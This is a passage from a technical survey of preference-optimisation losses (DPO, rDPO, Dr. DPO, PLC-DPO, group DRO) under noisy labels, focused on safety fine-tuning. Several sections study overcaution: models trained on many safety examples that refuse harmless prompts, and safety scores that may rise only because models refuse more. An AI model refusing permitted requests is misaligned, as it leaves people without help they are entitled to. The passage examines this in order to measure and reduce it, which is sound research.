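In a dataset of n pairs that all have margin m, the expected number of misjudged labels is therefore about n · e^(−m), which falls below 1 only when m is greater than log n. Luo and colleagues proved a precise version of this limit. If every margin is larger than log n by some fixed percentage, the probability that the best possible test identifies every flip approaches 1 as the dataset grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, and each label is as likely to be flipped as not, that probability approaches zero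 for any method.

For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9. A margin that large means 99.995 percent of judges prefer the same response, and few real preferences are that lopsided. If every pair had a margin of 5, the best test would still get about 130 labels wrong. If every pair had a margin of 2, it would get about 2,400 wrong.

Training doesn't require perfectly separating wrong labels from hard examples. A developer only needs to know which response is better, which can usually be determined by a majority of several independent labels, even if it's unclear whether a particular label was a slip or an honest minority opinion.

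### When a model confirms its own errors

PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and *RE-PO* all use the model's current predictions to judge the labels it is trained on. When the model is wrong, they can therefore discount or reverse the labels that would correct it.

Reversing suspicious labels is riskier than discounting them. Suppose a dataset has 100 correctly labeled pairs about a rare danger, and the model misranks all of them because of a habit it learned from more common requests. A loss that caps the influence of each pair would correct the habit slowly. A method that reverses the labels would instead reinforce the habit, and as the model grew more confident, the correct labels would look even more suspicious.

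Cho and colleagues built several protections into PLC-DPO. It begins with ordinary DPO, phases in the corrections, and makes only small corrections when the three states have similar weights. The first fifth of training accounted for 1.9 percent of the total correction. Without the gradual start and the limit on uncertain corrections, the average win rate fell from 59.0 to 48.9 percent, slightly below DPO's.

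They also checked whether the method was reinforcing its own mistakes. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, a random flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than a random unflipped one 73 percent of the time. Extending the period of ordinary DPO from 7 to 30 percent of training barely changed this figure. On pairs without added flips, the weight was also a fairly good predictor of whether a separate reward model would disagree with the label.

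These results are reassuring about random flips, but they are averages over the whole dataset. If the model were reversing correct labels on a topic that made up 1 percent of the pairs, the 73 percent figure would hardly change. The separate reward model wouldn't reveal the problem either if it had learned the same error. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

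Luo and colleagues' simulations show how hard it is to correct a model that starts out wrong. When they flipped labels based on a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO learned a preference direction about 34 degrees from the true one. RW-DPO reduced the error only to 32 degrees, while training on correct labels left an error of 9 degrees. The direction determines how the model ranks responses. Even with random flips, RW-DPO improved the direction by less than half a degree, so most of its gain in those tests came from estimating the strength of preferences more accurately.

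Wrong labels are hard to identify partly because, under RW-DPO's formula, reversing all of a model's preferences and replacing every reliability w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the recorded labels unchanged. Luo and colleagues start from a model trained with DPO, which favors whichever of the two versions makes most labels right. Their proof requires this starting model to point in nearly the right direction. If most labels on a topic are wrong, the starting model will probably be wrong there too, and RW-DPO will then discount the correct minority.

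Telling a wrong label from a hard example requires outside information, such as having human judges recheck a sample of the suspect labels on each topic. If the method marks 100 labels on one topic as suspect and the judges uphold 25 of the 30 they recheck, the model is probably at fault, and the marked pairs need more weight. If the judges uphold only 5, it is reasonable to reverse or drop the marked labels.

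## Which approach suits safety fine-tuning?

In safety fine-tuning, the worst failures are rare, but missing one can do great harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test prompts are dangerous. One model answers all 10 and handles the other 990 well. Another refuses all 10 but also refuses 10 harmless requests. Both behave correctly on 99 percent of the prompts. But if a dangerous answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the first model's errors are 100 times as bad in total as the second's.

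An average win rate can hide this difference. *DARC* (2026) notes that average scores can conceal persistent failures for particular groups of people. They can also conceal failures on particular kinds of request. A general benchmark may not even contain the relevant prompts. If one request in 1,000 is of some dangerous kind, a random sample of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, has a 45 percent chance of including none. Ranking training methods by average score can also put them in the wrong order for safety. When Liu and colleagues compared eight losses for the Skywork reward model, cross-entropy had the lowest average score but the highest safety score.

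Some model errors do more harm than others, but that doesn't settle whether safety training should emphasize errors, because the same is true of wrong labels. A flipped label that favors helping with a dangerous request trains the model to be dangerous, while one that favors refusing a harmless request trains it to be unhelpful. This difference in harm is a reason to treat the two kinds of pairs differently, but a weight function can't do so because it depends only on the margin.

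### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs. In 100 of them, the label is correct and the model is wrong, and the developer wants to fix these failures. Of the other 9,900 labels, 10 percent are flipped. If the model ranks all 9,900 of those pairs correctly, it disagrees with the label on the 100 real failures and the 990 flipped pairs, so only about 9 percent of the disagreements are real failures.

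If every misranked pair has a margin of −2 and every other pair has a margin of +2, the losses divide the total weight as follows:

| Loss | Real failures | Flipped pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8.0% | 79.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO | 4.4% | 43.1% | 52.5% |
| Sigmoid | 1.0% | 9.9% | 89.1% |
| Ignore every misranked pair | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The exponential loss gives the real failures eight times as much weight as the sigmoid loss does, but it puts most of its weight on pairs with flipped labels. Ignoring misranked pairs removes all the flipped pairs and all the real failures. Under the other three losses, the flipped pairs get 9.9 times the total weight of the real failures, because there are 9.9 times as many of them at the same margin, and no choice of weight function can change that ratio.

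The share of misranked pairs that are real failures depends on how noisy the labels are. It would be about half if only 1 percent of the 9,900 labels were flipped, and below 5 percent if 20 percent were. Public safety datasets may differ by even more than this. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program that looks for label errors flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39 percent of those in HH-RLHF. Such a program can also flag hard examples that are labeled correctly, so these figures aren't noise rates, but a policy that works on one dataset could easily fail on the other.

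The developer can also collect more labels. Suppose three new raters judge each of the 1,090 misranked pairs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of error. Their majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent

If the developer keeps only the pairs whose original label matches the majority, about 97 real failures and 28 flipped pairs remain, so 78 percent of the kept pairs are real failures. This takes 3,270 new labels, while relabeling the whole dataset would take 30,000. Only about 3 of the 965 pairs whose label the majority rejects are real failures, so reversing those labels would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

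Relabeling also makes it less important to know exactly how harmful each mistake is. Suppose losing a real failure does c times as much harm as training on a flipped label. Before relabeling, keeping all the misranked pairs is better than dropping them only if c is above 9.9. Afterward, the pairs that the majority upheld are worth keeping if c is above about 0.29, and the rejected ones only if c is above about 340. For values of c between those two, the developer should keep the upheld pairs and drop the rejected ones.

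A stricter rule isn't necessarily better for safety. Requiring all three raters to uphold the label would leave only one flipped pair, but would also drop 27 of the 100 real failures. Using the majority of five raters instead would keep 99 real failures and 8 flipped pairs, but would require 5,450 labels.

### When the new raters make the same mistakes

These results depend on the raters making independent errors. Suppose that 99 of the 990 flipped labels came from a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and that each new rater repeats those errors 90 percent of the time. The majority then upholds about 96 of those 99 labels, along with 25 of the other flipped ones, so real failures make up 45 percent of the remaining pairs instead of 78 percent. If all 990 flipped labels came from the shared bias, relabeling would leave that share at 9 percent.

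Relabeling can also remove the failures it was meant to find. Suppose an expert labeled the 100 real failures, and ordinary raters overlook the danger 70 percent of the time. A majority of three would uphold only 22 of the expert's labels, and a majority of five only 16, so adding raters from the same pool makes the result worse. This scenario is realistic, since the crowd in the DICES study often missed problems that an expert saw. For subtle dangers, a few labels from specialists could be more useful than many from the original pool.

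Specialist labels can also help correct the labels that nobody has rechecked. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of checked labels to estimate how error-prone each of the other labels is. Their method applies to feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up, and estimates a separate error rate for each direction. If μ is the chance that a rater records a true 1 as a 0, and ν is the chance that they record a true 0 as a 1, the method replaces the recorded label r with

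(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

For example, let 1 mean that a response is harmful and 0 that it is safe. If raters miss 30 percent of harmful responses of some kind and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones, a "harmful" label is corrected to 1.46 and a "safe" label to −0.08. The corrected labels then average 1 for harmful responses and 0 for safe ones. Reports of harm therefore count for more where raters tend to miss it, which a single noise rate can't achieve. The correction is right on average only if the estimated error rates are right, so the checked set has to include the rare dangers.

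### Evidence for emphasizing hard cases

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes a different kind of hard case. Its method, Hard Preference Sampling, trains a model to prefer the best response to a prompt over one of the others, usually one that a reward model scored almost as highly. The chance of picking a losing response with score r is proportional to e^(γr), so at γ = 5, a response that scores 1 point higher than another is 148 times as likely to be picked.

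Many losses learn from a full ranking of responses, so they also reward the model for preferring a somewhat harmful response to a very harmful one. Hard Preference Sampling avoids this by treating only the top response as good. This could matter for datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF, in which most of the preferred responses are unsafe, although it doesn't help when even the top response is harmful.

Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, a larger language model rated the new method better than ordinary DPO on 58.7 percent of prompts and worse on 13.6 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 56.1 and 11.2 percent. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, the average quality score was 3.93 out of 5 for the new method and 3.82 for DPO.

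These results suggest better answers but don't show fewer harmful ones, because the main results include no count of harmful responses. Zou and colleagues infer that there were fewer harmful responses from a larger average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses, which was 2.72 on HH-RLHF for their method and 0.35 for DPO. As explained earlier, that gap can grow while the preferred response becomes less probable. It is also a doubtful guide to safety because it can look much worse after training on the relevant data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap was negative for all 15 combinations of methods after training on that dataset. For their method with DPO, it was −5.36 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and +5.73 after training on HH-RLHF.

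The experiment also tested moving from easy cases to hard ones, rather than emphasizing hard cases from the start. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, and at negative values the method favors the easiest losing responses. Picking near-ties is also risky, because the reward model may have ranked them wrongly. If a response scores only 0.2 below the best one, 45 percent of judges would prefer it under the Bradley-Terry model.

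The case for emphasis is stronger when people have verified each failure. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, confirm that the responses are bad, and add corrected examples to the training data. When the model's prediction differs greatly from one of these labels, the prediction is almost always wrong. If 1 percent of verified labels are wrong, emphasis is the better choice down to a margin of −4.6, according to the earlier break-even calculation.

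In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues tested adversarial training on a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. After they trained the filter on examples that had fooled it, contractors using a search tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. The filter's performance on ordinary examples didn't get worse. The result is encouraging, but the filter only classified text, and contractors could still find failures.

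Training a model on verified failures among its own answers can teach it to refuse too much. If every added prompt is dangerous, refusing everything fits the new data perfectly. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning made models much safer, but that adding too many made them refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. They trained on example answers, but the same problem could easily arise with preference pairs. Developers can counter it by adding harmless prompts that look dangerous, with the helpful answer marked as preferred, and by measuring refusals on a separate set of such prompts.

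### Evidence for restraint

The safety data for the Skywork reward model had this balance between dangerous and harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues got their best results by keeping only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model had ranked correctly. That left 6,709 pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with about 87,000 training examples.

In the 10,000-pair example, this rule would drop every real failure. It can still improve safety, because the model may rank a tricky pair correctly by only a tiny margin, and more training widens that margin. But the model learns about its existing failures only if they resemble the pairs that remain.

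The evidence for the filter is also thin. Liu and colleagues say that the improvement appeared in an internal test, but they give no figures. On the public RewardBench test, the larger model's safety accuracy was 92.0 percent with the final collection of about 80,000 pairs and 91.9 percent with the original 378,000. The smaller model's was 90.6 percent with the final collection and 91.5 percent with the original. The two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't refute the internal result. A better test would relabel the misranked adversarial pairs and add back only those whose new labels matched the originals.

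### Robust losses on safety tests

Few published studies have compared robust losses on safety measures. The most extensive comparison comes from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They trained four open models on PKU-SafeRLHF without adding flipped labels, then gave them harmful prompts from four other benchmarks. Two automated judges decided whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the benchmarks and judges.

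| Loss | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.9 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 23.9 |
| cDPO | 39.6 | 21.6 | 31.7 | 21.0 |
| DPO | 38.1 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| rDPO | 35.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 19.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Discounting errors can't explain all of the improvement over DPO. Dr. DPO discounts them and got strong results, but rDPO also did much better than DPO on three of the four models, and it makes a larger update than DPO on every label, including the ones the model contradicts.

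Another explanation fits the order of the losses better. If most labels favor the more cautious response, a loss that exaggerates the majority's view will produce a more cautious model. That would reduce unsafe answers even if no labels were wrong, and it could also increase needless refusals. In the earlier example of raters who favor flattery, the model's confidence in the majority's view was lowest under cDPO and increased through DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. Unsafe answers decrease in the same order.

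The experiment can't rule out overcaution, because a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues argue that their own method doesn't make models overly cautious, since its win rates rose as unsafe answers fell. However, they treat a higher win rate as a sign of greater safety, so refusals may have raised it too. The judges also disagreed on the HarmBench benchmark, where one called 87.5 percent of the untrained Llama 3 8B's answers unsafe and the other only 23.5 percent.

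Yang and colleagues' method, ShaPO, makes the model's safety behavior less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. It perturbs the 1 percent of neurons most closely tied to safety in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the model to perform well despite the perturbation. Adding ShaPO to DPO lowered the unsafe rate on the other benchmarks from 28.8 to 26.3 percent, as scored by one of the judges. Replacing DPO with Dr. DPO made a far larger difference, so most of the gain in their headline results probably comes from the underlying loss.

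Zhu and colleagues tested safety by training on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF with flipped labels and having an automated evaluator judge how many answers were safe. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, 42 percent of answers were safe under DPO, 48 percent under cDPO, 49 percent under rDPO, 50 percent under Dr. DPO and 55 percent under their own method, PORT.

The benefit was smaller when the errors were more realistic. With 40 percent of labels flipped at random, Dr. DPO's safety rate was 10 points higher than DPO's, and PORT's was 15 points higher. When close pairs were more likely to have flipped labels, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO was 6 points and PORT's was 11.

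Every run in Zhu and colleagues' main results includes added flips, so these results can't show whether robust losses improve safety at ordinary noise rates. The reported win rates provide little separate information about helpfulness, because they rise by about 0.8 points for each extra point of safety, almost without exception.

Researchers tested two other methods less directly for safety. In their work on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which trains a reward model while leaving out labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar responses. After the researchers flipped some of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM cut the reward model's squared error by about a third. Language models trained with that reward improved less, gaining 1 to 5 points on three safety tests. Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent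 pattern. It could also discard correct labels if the reward model is wrong about a whole category of similar requests.

*TLRS-DPO* (2026), which scores the risk of individual words, reports a safety rate of 86.8 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for DPO. But its test with flipped labels used AlpacaEval's general instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the safety gain remains when labels are wrong.

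None of these four studies reports a rate of needless refusals in its main safety results, so we can't tell whether a robust loss made a model better at recognizing danger or just more willing to refuse.

### Protecting a rare category

Developers can also emphasize whole categories instead of individual pairs. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the data into groups and trains the model to reduce the highest average loss of any group:

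minimize, over models, the maximum over groups g of L_g

After each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(s · L_g), where L_g is the average loss in group g and s is a small positive number, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups on which the model does badly gradually get more influence.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs concern self-harm. Ordinary training gives them 1 percent of the total weight. If group DRO raises that to 50 percent, each self-harm pair counts 99 times as much as a pair from the rest of the data. If 10 of the 100 labels are flipped, group DRO raises their weight by the same factor as the 90 correct ones, so the correct labels still have nine times as much total weight. Worst-case training on individual pairs would instead concentrate weight on the flipped labels, because they have the highest losses.

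Group DRO therefore protects a rare category without relying on every label in it being correct. Combining it with a capped loss, such as the sigmoid loss, can also reduce the influence of flipped pairs within each group. If the model were confidently wrong about the whole category, the cap would still discount the correct labels, but the larger group weight would partly make up for this.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to groups of users, giving more weight to the group the model currently serves worst. Harm categories would be a natural alternative if someone has sorted the prompts into them. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers the groups automatically and finds that adding group DRO to reinforcement learning gives better results than PPO, the standard algorithm,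 alone. Neither result shows that the method reduces rare safety failures.

Wrong labels can still mislead group DRO by raising a group's average loss. Suppose 30 percent of the labels about weapons are flipped, and the model has already learned all it can from them. Its average loss on that group is 0.61 and can't go lower. In the self-harm group, 5 percent of the labels are flipped, and the model favors the better response by a margin of only 0.5. Its average loss there is 0.50, which more training could lower to 0.20. Group DRO would concentrate on the weapons group because its loss is higher, even though more training can't reduce it.

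Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's average would correct this. The weapons group would then score zero and the self-harm group 0.30. The developer would need to know each group's noise rate, which again requires checking a sample of its labels.

A few outliers can have the same effect in a small group. One flipped pair with a margin of −8 has a DPO loss of about 8, so in a group of 20 it raises the average by 0.4. Merging very small categories or capping each pair's loss reduces this risk. Problems can also go unnoticed in larger categories, because group DRO uses only the average loss within each group. As *TPO* (2026) points out, it doesn't account for changes within a group. A model could do well on the self-harm category as a whole and still fail on requests phrased in a new way.
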